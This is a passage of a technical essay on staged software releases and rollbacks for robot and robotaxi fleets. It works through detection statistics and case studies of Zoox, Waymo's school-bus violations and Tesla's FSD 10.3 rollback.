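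Counting events works well for faults that affect ordinary driving, such as jerky braking or frequent calls for remote help. Uber has a system that automatically reverses app features that cause regressions. In one Uber example, engineers need about 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a common measure has not worsened by more than 3%. An operator could collect that many robotaxi trips within days, but almost none would include a cyclist crossing a highway.

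Even with heavy traffic, staged releases catch only some problems. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation app Waze estimates staged releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. Some of the remaining incidents probably have nothing to do with new releases.

### Choosing which robots go first

The comparison is fair only if the two groups work in similar conditions. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing the service before and after, because so much else changes over time. If a robotaxi fleet got a new version on the first day of the school holidays, hard stops near schools would become rarer whichever version the cars were running.

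Season, city and hardware can all differ between groups. The simplest remedy is to choose cars at random within each city and vehicle type, and compare them with cars of the same type in the same city during the same weeks. This reduces the risk of blaming the software for a difference in the streets or the sensors. But matching quickly makes the groups small. If 150 cars are spread over ten cities and two vehicle types, each combination has seven or eight cars, which together drive about 8,000 miles a week.

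In July, the first group will encounter no ice, whichever cars the operator picks. The encounter rate *r* is then zero, so there is no chance of seeing a failure on ice. The operator can send some cars somewhere colder, if it has permission to drive there, or keep the new version off icy roads until it has evidence from winter driving.

Guidance for online services does not always suit rare events. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide for the software release tool Spinnaker, recommends a control group of the same size as the canary group, started at the same time and given the same type and amount of traffic. With a control group of only 150 cars, confirming the regression around scooter riders would take about twenty weeks instead of ten, because most of the old version's encounters would be left out. An operator would do better to keep every comparable car in the control group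 and adjust for mileage.

The operator can also raise *r* by sending canary cars to places where the rare situation is more common. Waymo's test vehicles met large crowds far more often in San Francisco than in Chandler, so a fault in handling crowds would take about 50 times as many miles to show up in Chandler. If the 150 cars were routed to meet five times as many scooter riders, the chance of a week without a failure would fall from 53% to 4%. The control cars would need the same routes.

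Routing helps only with situations someone has thought of, and premise 1 has the same weakness. Routing also puts scooter riders in the chosen neighbourhood at more risk, because they would meet an unproven version more often than anyone else, without being asked. Safety drivers in those cars would reduce the danger, but a driver who takes over early may prevent the failure the operator wants to observe.

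Cars in the two groups also affect one another. If a canary car stops in a lane for no reason, a control car behind it may have to brake hard, and that event would count against the old version in a simple tally. Google gives a similar warning about services that share infrastructure, and recommends checking absolute limits as well as the difference between groups.

### Near-misses as an early sign

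A car that brakes late for cyclists will usually come close to several before it hits one. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a hierarchy that traffic researchers use for such events. Interactions are ordinary encounters between road users, conflicts are interactions that approach a collision, and near-misses are conflicts severe enough to deserve a safety review. Researchers usually identify near-misses by setting a threshold on a measure such as time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Credible results require precise, unbroken records of how everyone moved, and a robotaxi collects much of this data as it drives.

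Near-misses and similar events are far more common than crashes. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking detected through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. On local roads in California, drivers braked hard about 30,000 times per million miles and crashed about 7.5 times, so hard braking was some 4,000 times as frequent. Stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as road type and number of lanes.

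However, the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient linking hard braking to crashes was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only about 1% more in California. Because the study compares places, it does not show that a driver or driving model that brakes hard more often will crash more often on the same road. The hard-braking data came from a recent month, while the crashes were spread over years, so the study could capture only influences that stay fairly stable, such as road layout.

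A count of hard braking can be misleading for a retrained model. A version that no longer notices cyclists will not brake for them, so its count could fall. A more cautious version might brake earlier and harder, as in the Waymo comparison where engineers preferred the candidate, and so raise the count. The distance left to the cyclist is a better measure because it shrinks whether the car brakes late or not at all.

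*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) raises a broader objection to near-miss measures. Many encounters with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers disagree about which values signal danger, except when the values are very low. The paper concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking relative severity but not for estimating absolute risk. As with a biased simulator, this matters less when an operator is only comparing two versions, but the operator still has to assume that near-misses indicate the same collision risk in both. A new version that plans closer passes and carries them out more precisely could have more near-misses without having more collisions.

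The more important limit is that measuring near-misses raises *f*, the share of encounters that show something wrong, but does not change *r*. At best, every encounter reveals the weakness and *f* is 1. For the scooter riders, this cuts the chance of a week without any sign of the fault from 53% to 4%. It changes nothing for the highway cyclist, because that example already assumed that the new version fails every time. The 150 cars have less than a 2% chance of meeting such a cyclist in a week.

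Comparing margins, as in simulated tests, also gives more information per encounter. Suppose the old version stops an average of 8 metres short of a scooter rider, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the new version averages only 4. Over three encounters, the average has a standard error of about 1.2 metres, so the new version's average would typically be about 3.5 standard errors below the old one. Three encounters could be enough to reveal the change, even if the car hit no one.

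An operator can also raise *r* by looking for the same weakness in more common situations. A version that brakes late for cyclists crossing a highway might also brake slightly late for cyclists crossing city streets, which the cars encounter every day. That would make the regression much easier to catch. But retraining might worsen the network's handling of cyclists at highway speed and not at 25 miles per hour, and then city driving would not reveal the fault.

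### What a longer trial costs

The most obvious way to increase exposure is to run the first stage longer. Keeping the 150 cars on the new version for 33 days instead of seven raises the chance of seeing a scooter failure from 47% to 95%. It also delays any improvements in the new version for the rest of the fleet.

To compare the harm from waiting with the harm from releasing early, suppose that the old version has two collisions per million miles and that the new one would normally have 10% fewer. The other 2,850 cars drive 427,500 miles a day, so holding them back for another 26 days causes about 2.2 collisions that the new version would have avoided. Suppose also that the scooter fault, if present, would cause 18 failures after a full release before the operator withdrew the version. If each failure does as much harm as a collision, the longer trial is worthwhile only if more than about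 one release in four has such a fault. If the failures are much more serious than ordinary collisions, the longer trial is worthwhile even if such faults are much rarer.

Longer trials also slow down releases. Google strongly advises testing only one canary version at a time, because overlapping trials confuse the comparison. An operator running 33-day trials one after another could release about eleven versions a year. A company like Kodiak, which has a new candidate every week, would have to skip most of its candidates or combine their changes into larger releases.

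Google suggests a compromise, a trial in several stages. The first stage is small and uses only the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests, and later stages use larger groups and subtler measures. A robot operator could do the same, looking for stops and software faults in the first few days, changes in following distance or hard braking in the next stage, and rare failures over the whole rollout. This allows the most miles for rare failures to appear, but most of the fleet may already have the new version when the first one occurs.

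Tesla avoids much of the problem with its large group of customer testers, but most operators don't have one.

### Zoox: a whole fleet smaller than the canary group

Zoox, a robotaxi company, had 105 driverless vehicles on public roads in the summer of 2026, fewer than the 150 cars in the example's canary group. On 20 June, one of them, with nobody inside, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and a remote worker guided it out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the affected software had been on the road since 23 April, and Zoox found no similar events. On 15 July, it released a fix to all the vehicles in use.

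The fault may not have been a regression. Zoox said the fix improved its existing smoke detection, but did not report whether its earlier software would have handled the scene better. The case still shows how long a rare failure can take to appear in a small fleet. If all 105 cars drove 150 miles a day, as assumed in the example, they covered about 910,000 miles in the 58 days between 23 April and the event on 20 June.

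A single event gives a very rough estimate of how often the fault would recur. The 95% interval runs from once in about 160,000 miles to once in 36 million. At the middle estimate of once in 910,000 miles, a canary group of five cars would take about ten years to reach a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and all 105 cars would take nearly six months. For a fleet of this size, staging the release can limit how many cars have a fault, but it will rarely reveal a fault that appears only in unusual situations.

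Zoox can add exposure by using its supervised test cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* describes an earlier recall of 332 vehicles, including both robotaxis and retrofitted test cars with drivers. If all 332 ran the new version, a failure with the scooter riders would have a 95% chance of appearing within about 15 days, compared with about 48 days for the 105 robotaxis alone. But a fault that depends on the robotaxi's own hardware might not appear on the test cars.

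Other companies' experience could help too. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA had documented multiple cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter to the companies from the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, who wrote that such scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". One small fleet may meet a smoke-filled street once in two months, while the whole industry meets many. If operators shared these encounters, Zoox could estimate *r* much better and build a test for smoke before its own cars met any. It would still have to measure *f* itself, because another company's failure does not show how Zoox's retrained model would behave.

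## Recognising a regression in service: Waymo and stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are far more common than smoke-filled streets. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who wrote in January 2026 that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". So when Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped buses in 2025, the fault was unlikely to stay hidden for lack of encounters. The case mainly tests premise 4, that someone recognises a failure and ties it to the new version.

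All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. Drivers must stay stopped until the signals end, because children may be crossing the road.

### The fault that Waymo reported

Waymo's recall filing of 10 December 2025 with NHTSA covers 3,067 vehicles that ran its fifth-generation driverless software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release replaced it. Cars running this software would slow or stop for a school bus, but sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

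Waymo blamed a feature that keeps its cars from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the feature could treat it as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. The feature was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes triggered the feature at the wrong moment. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of knock-on effect.

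By Waymo's account, earlier versions did not start moving early for this reason, so this was a regression. Neither Waymo nor the regulators have attributed it to retraining. The new prediction method could have been a retrained network, a different network design or ordinary code, so the case is not evidence of forgetting.

A regression suite could easily have missed this fault. The cars usually slowed or stopped, so they would have passed a scenario that ended once the car had stopped. Only a scenario that continued until the bus retracted its arm could have shown the car leaving too early. Outsiders can't tell which kind of scenario Waymo's suite used.

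### September to November 2025

The first event that Waymo ties to the fault happened on 22 September 2025. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the event through its own field monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. The August release was then 33 days old. It had reached most of the fleet about a week earlier, so the staged part of the rollout was largely finished before the first known failure.

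The early cars probably met enough stopped school buses for at least one car to fail before the broad release. If the fleet met 3,000 stopped buses a week, a canary group of 5% would have met 150 a week, or about 600 in the four weeks before that release. If the new version failed at one bus in 200, the group had a 95% chance of at least one failure. The school district in Austin, Texas, later counted 1.5 violations a week, which is one failure per 200 buses if a tenth of Waymo's encounters were in Austin. If a fifth were, the rate is one in 400 and the chance falls to 78%. The early cars may have failed without anyone recognising it, or they may have avoided failure by luck. Testing before the release probably involved fewer stopped buses, because much of it would have fallen in the school holidays, when few school buses are running.

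Another event, in Atlanta, became public when the local station WXIA-TV aired video of it in September, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car, which had no safety driver on board, came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. Waymo said the lights and the stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

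NHTSA also dates the Atlanta event to 22 September, but it isn't clear whether this is the event in Waymo's filing. The car in the filing slowed to 5 miles per hour, whereas the Atlanta car stopped and then drove around the bus.

On 17 October the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, in response to media reports. It reasoned that because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, other similar incidents had very probably happened already.

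Also in October, Waymo's engineers were analysing a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with the stop arm out, and traced it to the feature for priority vehicles. The filing gives no exact date, so the analysis may have begun before or after the regulator's inquiry. The Austin district first contacted Waymo late that month, after the district's cameras had recorded a dozen violations, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025), which relays a local newspaper. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix, and by 17 November every affected car had it.

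Waymo's monitors recorded the earliest known event, but the company only later identified it as the first case of this fault. In between, a television station broadcast a similar failure and a regulator opened a file on it. Premise 4 was eventually true for this fault, since engineers recognised it and tied it to the August release. But they did so about a month after most of the fleet had the new version, which is too late to support the claim that a staged rollout catches a bad version first.

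Linking the violations to the August release was probably harder than it looks in hindsight. Schools reopened at about the same time, so school-bus violations would have risen in September with any version. Engineers had to divide the violations by the number of buses the cars met. Once the whole fleet had the new release, they could compare it only with older records, because no cars were still running the previous version.

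### Violations after the fix

The best outside evidence comes from cameras on Austin's school buses. The district put them on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags possible violations, and staff at the camera company BusPatrol discard the doubtful ones. The district's police then decide whether to mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) explains.

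In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, the school district Austin ISD (2025) listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of these five, a car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to the district, Waymo declined.

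Some of those five violations may have involved the old software, because the fix was only starting to go out on 5 November. The old software doesn't account for the later ones. The district reported a 20th violation by 1 December, then others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24.

Four days after the district's letter, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school hours or developed a fix, and whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall. The filing doesn't mention the email, but it shows that the board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

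Austin's count shows that the violations continued after the fix, but it is too small to show how much the fix helped. Waymo said that it had seen "material improvement", and the count is consistent with that. The district recorded five more violations in eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. However, school holidays took up at least two of those weeks, leaving at most six school weeks. At the old rate, the district would have recorded about nine violations in six school weeks, and chance alone would produce five or fewer at least 12% of the time. The number of Waymo cars near Austin's buses may also have changed.

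Waymo and the district also ran tests together in early December. Austin provided a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests its engineers were also concerned about whether the cars could recognise a bus's signals, a separate issue from the priority-vehicle feature. The violations on 11, 13 and 19 December came after this session.

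The event of 12 January had yet another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on an undivided road. It sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. A better model would not have corrected the worker's answer, though one that classified the scene with more confidence might not have sent the question.

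The NTSB is also investigating a violation on 14 January, when a car passed a bus on a special-needs route. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that it is investigating another on 25 March. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The safety researcher Koopman expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

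### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. The agency's reason, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), was that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025. NHTSA will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

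The word "majority" doesn't establish that the violations became more frequent. Only about two months passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the completion of the fix, while NHTSA's evaluation stayed open for nearly a year afterwards. People were also more likely to look for violations and report them once the case was in the news.

The agency has kept confidential both its total and the number of incidents that Waymo itself reported, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a website that reports on AI failures. The published figures still give some idea of the total. Austin knew of 16 violations by 18 November 2025. If NHTSA counted them all, its finding that most incidents came after the fix means there were at least 17 later ones. The later Austin violations described above number at most ten, and Atlanta's count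 rose from six in early December to nine in late January, which adds perhaps three more. The agency therefore probably knows of others, some of which may come from Waymo's own records. If so, the company's monitoring recorded failures that no bus camera or reporter made public.

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better evidence than the earlier figures because the period includes about four months of school, in which Austin alone would have recorded around ten violations at 0.6 a week. If the statement is accurate, the violations that cameras can catch had become much rarer by the spring, though this took several months and more than one update. Incidents may still have occurred without citations, as the first known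 one did.

The query was still open on 20 November. The Straits Times reported that Waymo announced two more recalls that day, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

### Several causes with the same symptom

Atlanta's school district recorded its nine violations "since May 2025", according to Blad, so at least one seems to be older than the August release, and the fault Waymo reported can't explain it. The recall filing mostly concerns cars that yielded to a bus and then left too early, but Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, said some Waymo cars did not stop at all before passing a bus. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes a video from 19 December in which a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it.

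Waymo attributed 12 citations to the reported fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. When Waymo filed the recall, Austin alone had counted 20 violations, so at least eight were not among those 12. Some of these may have had other causes, such as a blocked view of the signals, and others may have happened outside those dates.

When violations have more than one cause, engineers can easily misjudge both a release and its fix. Suppose a fleet illegally passes four buses a week because its cars sometimes don't see the signals, and a new version adds six violations a week by setting off early. If engineers blame the release for all ten, they will expect the fix to end them and may think it has failed when four a week continue. If they know about the original four, they may blame the same weakness for the other six and miss the regression. To avoid both mistakes, they have to sort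 violations by cause and compare the versions within each group.

Remote workers' answers need their own group too. If engineers file the 12 January event under human error, they may not ask why the new version needed help at that bus. If they count it as a failure of the driving model, they may retrain a model that had made the right decision.

### Whether the cars were better than human drivers

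In December 2025, Peña said the updates had made Waymo's performance around school buses "better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Human drivers do break this law often. On 12 January, four other vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo car did, and a fifth followed it.

Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing stopped school buses by the time Waymo's cars had received 24, so Waymo's share was at most 0.34%. If Waymo's cars made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin, they broke the law less often per encounter than other vehicles did, and if they made up less, more often. Waymo has not published its share of these encounters. NHTSA asked the company how many times each of its cars had met a stopped bus, which would make it possible to calculate a rate.

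Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, compared Waymo with human drivers. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester had not received a second citation, while Waymo had received 24. This is somewhat unfair, because a fleet meets far more buses than one commuter does, and even a very careful fleet would collect several citations. But Pickford has a point about correction, because a human driver usually changes after a ticket. A fleet with a shared model ought to be able to correct every car at once, but in this case the correction took a good deal longer.

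As with Waymo's collision-avoidance criteria, even a favourable comparison with human drivers would not have shown whether the August release was worse than the previous one.

### Signals that a smooth manoeuvre does not set off

A monitor counts only the events that someone has defined as failures. Most of the signals operators use in a staged rollout were designed to detect crashes, near-misses and stuck cars, and a car that stops for a school bus but drives off too early may cause none of these.

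| Signal | What sets it off | Effect of setting off too early beside a bus |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact with something | None, because Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault |
| Hard braking | A sudden loss of speed | None, because the car slows gently and pulls away |
| Small gap to a pedestrian | A person close to the car | Fires only if somebody is near |
| Takeover | A safety driver takes control | None in a driverless car |
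| Request for remote help | The car's uncertainty | Fires only if the car is unsure, and a wrong answer ends the matter |
| Blocked or stranded car | A long stop | The car stops for less time, so the figure improves |
| Traffic violation | Movement past an active stop arm | Fires, if the record shows the arm as active |

A version that waited less time at stopped school buses would score slightly better on Waymo's impeded progress criterion. A distance measure would also have missed many of the violations, since The Independent reports that children were visible in only seven of at least 22 recordings.

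A failure that ends in a crash gets attention much faster. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked hard from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries. An event like this would trigger both collision and hard-braking signals. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week. After the Atlanta event, the agency took 25 days and acted on a television report.

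The obvious remedy is to count traffic violations directly. Waymo evidently did this in some form, because its October analysis started from the rate at which its cars passed extended stop arms. But the count depends on how the monitor decides whether a bus was active. If the monitor relies on what the car perceived at the time, it repeats the car's mistakes. Waymo says its car in Atlanta couldn't see the lights or the sign when it set off, so a record made at that moment would contain no violation. The record from 12 January would include a worker's answer that the bus wasn't active.

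A monitor can do better by reviewing the whole event. The Atlanta car then drove along the left side of the bus, where the stop arm was out, so its cameras probably recorded the arm a few seconds after its decision. After every bus encounter, a program could check whether the arm was out at any time while the car was moving past. It would also need to account for local law, since many states exempt traffic on the far side of a divided road.

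Average driving behaviour would not have revealed this regression. Suppose cars wait 25 seconds on average at a stopped bus, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, and the new version leaves 20 seconds early at one bus in 200. The average wait falls by only 0.1 seconds. A canary group that meets 150 buses in a week can measure that average only to within about 1.2 seconds, so it would not detect the change. A count of early departures would show it, but only if someone had already thought to count them.

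Engineers could look for regressions without defining a violation by comparing the new version with the old one in the same scene. They could run the old version in shadow mode on cars that the new version is driving. When the new version set off beside a bus and the old version would have waited, the log would record the disagreement. This would catch the new fault but not older ones, where both versions would have gone. Filtering for disagreements about whether to move when a person or a bus is nearby would make the relevant ones easier to find.

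### Outside reports as detectors

The school bus cameras were independent of the car, so they detected failures that its own records could miss. They filmed from the bus, their software was built for a different purpose, and people applied Texas traffic law to the footage. Waymo's Critic shares a foundation model with the driving software and might misread a bus's lights in the same way, but a camera on the bus would still record the car going past.

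The cameras record only what happens next to a bus, and only on buses that have them. The published counts come from Austin and Atlanta, although Waymo also carried passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The lack of similar counts from those cities could mean that the cars did better there, or just that nobody was counting violations. The cameras were also slow as a warning system. The district contacted Waymo about a month after 25 September, the date of the first citation that the company ties to the fault. The footage does not show the software version, so only Waymo could connect a violation to a release.

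Regulators depend heavily on such reports because no rule requires companies to report every failure. A standing NHTSA order covers certain crashes, but it may not cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA (2025) therefore asked Waymo about incidents that were not reportable under the order. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and how it monitored whether its cars obeyed the signals on buses. Waymo's answers would be the clearest evidence of whether its own monitoring or outsiders found most of the failures.

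An operator can get outside reports faster and make them more useful by asking school districts for footage as soon as they record it, matching each event to the version the car was running, and adding confirmed cases to the regression suite. It could also compare the footage with its own logs. If cameras recorded 20 violations and the company's monitors flagged 15 of them, the monitors missed about a quarter of the failures that cameras could see, and engineers could use the five missed events to correct the monitors.

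Warehouse operators can similarly learn of failures from their customers. An arm that packs the wrong bottle doesn't drop anything, stop or call for help, so the error counts as a success and goes unnoticed until the buyer opens the box. Returns arrive days later, and the operator can tie them to a release only if it has recorded which arm packed each order and which version that arm was running.

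## Stopping and reversing a release

Once engineers have linked a failure to a new version, premise 5 requires the operator to keep that version from reaching more robots and to make the robots already running it behave safely again, both before the last step of the rollout.

Stopping a release from spreading is easier than reversing it. The operator withdraws the package from the servers that supply it. But some robots may have already downloaded the new version without installing it, and a truck that is offline during the withdrawal could install it at its next stop, hours later. Engineers can prevent this by having each robot check with the server just before installing and keep its current version if it gets no answer.

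### How a robot returns to an earlier version

A common design gives a robot's computer two storage slots for its software. The robot runs from one slot while the new version downloads into the other, then switches to the new version at the next restart. The old version stays in its slot, so the robot can roll back by restarting from it, which takes minutes and needs no download.

Each package carries a digital signature. The operator computes a short code from the package's contents and signs it with a secret key. The robot uses a matching public key to confirm that the package came from the operator and that nobody has altered it.

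After restarting, the robot runs a health check before it returns to work. The check confirms that the model loads, every sensor sends data and the software finishes its cycles on time. It can also run the model on a few stored images and compare the outputs with those that engineers recorded before the release. If something fails, the start-up program automatically returns to the old slot. This protects against a damaged download or a missing file. But a model that brakes late for cyclists loads normally and reproduces the recorded outputs exactly, so it passes the check and stays on the robot until a person orders a rollback.

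A vehicle can't drive while its computer restarts, so it should switch versions only while parked. A robotaxi can do this when it returns to charge, but a long-haul truck may be a day from its depot, and the owner of a private car usually chooses when to install.

For a fleet that an operator owns, this wait does little harm compared with the time needed to recognise a rare fault. In the earlier example, 3,000 robotaxis ran a version that failed with a scooter rider once every 250,000 miles. If each car returns to its depot every ten hours, the average car will be five hours from its next return when the order goes out. The fleet drives about 94,000 miles in that time, with an average of about 0.4 failures, compared with 18 in the ten days that the example allowed for recognising the fault.

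Two slots hold only two versions, so each new release overwrites the older one. Waymo's engineers traced the school-bus fault about a month after most of the fleet had the August release. An operator that released every week would by then have overwritten its last good version three weeks earlier and would have to send it again. Robots could download it quickly enough, since a model with 2.7 billion weights, the size of π0.5, takes up about 5.4 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and downloads in about 14 minutes at 50 megabits per second. Dealing with everything else that has changed in those three weeks is harder.

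### What can prevent a rollback

Old weights need the software, maps and settings they were built for. If technicians have since fitted new cameras, the old software may not be able to read their calibration, and the old model may never have trained on their images. If a city has rebuilt a junction, the cars' old map is wrong there, and the new one works only if the old software can read it. A customer who fine-tuned add-on modules for a robot arm's new base model can't attach them to the old one.

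Operators often put security fixes in the same package as new weights, so reversing the whole package reopens the security holes. If they package the weights separately, they can restore the old weights and keep the rest of the release. But the old weights may never have run on a robot with the newer software, so engineers would have to test the combination, at least for mismatches such as a change in how the model's actions are scaled.

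Protection against downgrades can also block a rollback. An attacker who knows of a hole in an old version could try to install that version on a robot, and its signature would be valid because the operator signed it. Many devices therefore keep a counter in protected memory that can only go up, and they reject any package with a lower number. To roll back such a device, the operator must publish the old weights again under a higher number.

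The operator may also have extended the ODD since the old version was in service. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo expanded its California service area in August 2026. To return to its July software in September, Waymo would have had to show that the older version could drive safely in the added areas, or withdraw from them.

Finally, a rollback brings back the old version's faults, some of which the new version was meant to fix. Assume again that the old version has two collisions per million miles and that the new one, apart from the scooter fault, has 1.8. A rollback then adds 0.2 collisions per million miles but removes the four failures per million miles that the scooter fault causes. If each failure does about as much harm as a collision, the operator should clearly roll back.

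The choice is less obvious for a version that hits every cyclist who crosses a highway. The fleet meets such a cyclist only once every ten million miles, so the fault causes 0.1 collisions per million miles, and a rollback would raise the total. Rolling back is justified only if hitting a cyclist at highway speed does more than twice as much harm as an average collision. It almost certainly does, because the cyclist would probably die, so the operator should roll back despite the higher collision rate.

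### Tesla's version 10.3

In October 2021 Tesla publicly reversed a release of its Full Self-Driving test software. It had planned to release version 10.3 on Friday 22 October, according to Teixeira and Jin of Reuters. On Saturday its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that internal testers had found a regression in some left turns at traffic lights, and that the fixed version would probably come out the next day. Premises 1 and 2 were therefore true for the left turns, since Tesla had a test for them and the test showed the fault. Tesla also acted on the result by delaying the release.

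Customers then found a different fault. Their cars repeatedly warned of collisions when there was no danger, and some braked for no reason. The Drive's *Tesla Pulls FSD Beta Update, Issues Quick Fix After Harsh Driver Feedback* also describes complaints about steering and cruise control. In one reported case, a Tesla that had updated overnight braked, tried to steer around an object that wasn't there, and nearly hit another car, although its driver was not using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The update had evidently affected safety functions that work while a person is driving, so owners could not avoid the fault by leaving the test features off.

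On Sunday, less than a day after the release, Musk wrote that Tesla was "rolling back to 10.2 temporarily". Some owners then found that their cars had lost the test software. Tesla soon sent out a corrected version, 10.3.1. Drivers told The Drive that the false warnings had lowered their safety scores and that the new version had not restored them. Tesla also used these scores to set premiums for some insurance customers.

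Tesla then recalled 11,704 cars, though it knew of no crashes. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the cause was communication errors in the software, so the false warnings are not evidence of forgetting. The left-turn regression might have come from retraining, but Tesla did not say whether it did.

Musk defended the release by saying that internal testing can't cover every hardware configuration in all conditions. That is true and a good reason to have a canary group, but it doesn't explain why the first group needed to be so large. The size of the recall suggests that about 11,700 cars got version 10.3 within a day. If the fault affected even one car in 20 on its first day, a first group of 100 cars would have had a better than 99% chance of revealing it.

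The speed of the left-turn fix is also a concern. Engineers were still working on it on Saturday and customers had it by Sunday, so the final version can't have had more than about a day of testing. No public evidence links the false warnings to the short testing time, but a week of comparison like Kodiak's would have given testers more chances to hear them.

Premise 5 was true in this case. The fault stayed within a small first group of cars, and Tesla had a compatible older version ready. The recall covered about 1.5% as many cars as the 765,000 in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation at the time. It also helped that false alarms are obvious to drivers.

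Reversing a release can also have legal consequences. Less than a month before the recall, NHTSA had asked Tesla why it fixed an earlier safety problem by over-the-air update without filing a recall notice. Gizmodo quotes the agency's position that a maker must file one for any update that reduces an unreasonable safety risk. This requirement makes faults public, which helps everyone else, but it may also make a company slower to admit that a release needs reversing.

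### Waymo's limits on where its cars drive

Waymo's first response to its 2026 faults was usually to keep its cars away from the places where they failed. On 20 April, an empty car reached flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected that the road might be impassable, and drove on at a lower speed. That same day, Waymo added restrictions to keep its cars out of conditions where they were likely to meet flooded, faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restrictions covered all 3,791 affected cars by the end of the day, whereas Waymo's software remedies have taken days or weeks to reach the whole fleet. The restrictions took effect quickly because Waymo applied them through weather controls and maps, without changing how the cars drove.

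Rolling back the software would probably not have helped. The filing covers systems produced since March 2022 and does not name a release that introduced the fault, so there may have been no earlier version without it. If engineers had later rolled back the software for some other reason, they would have had to keep the new maps, because older maps lacked some of the flood limits.

Waymo could have acted sooner. Traffic Technology Today, a trade publication, reports that another empty Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April, 16 days earlier. The weather limits also did not solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect, and a short, heavy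 storm can flood a street that nobody had marked as a risk. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report.

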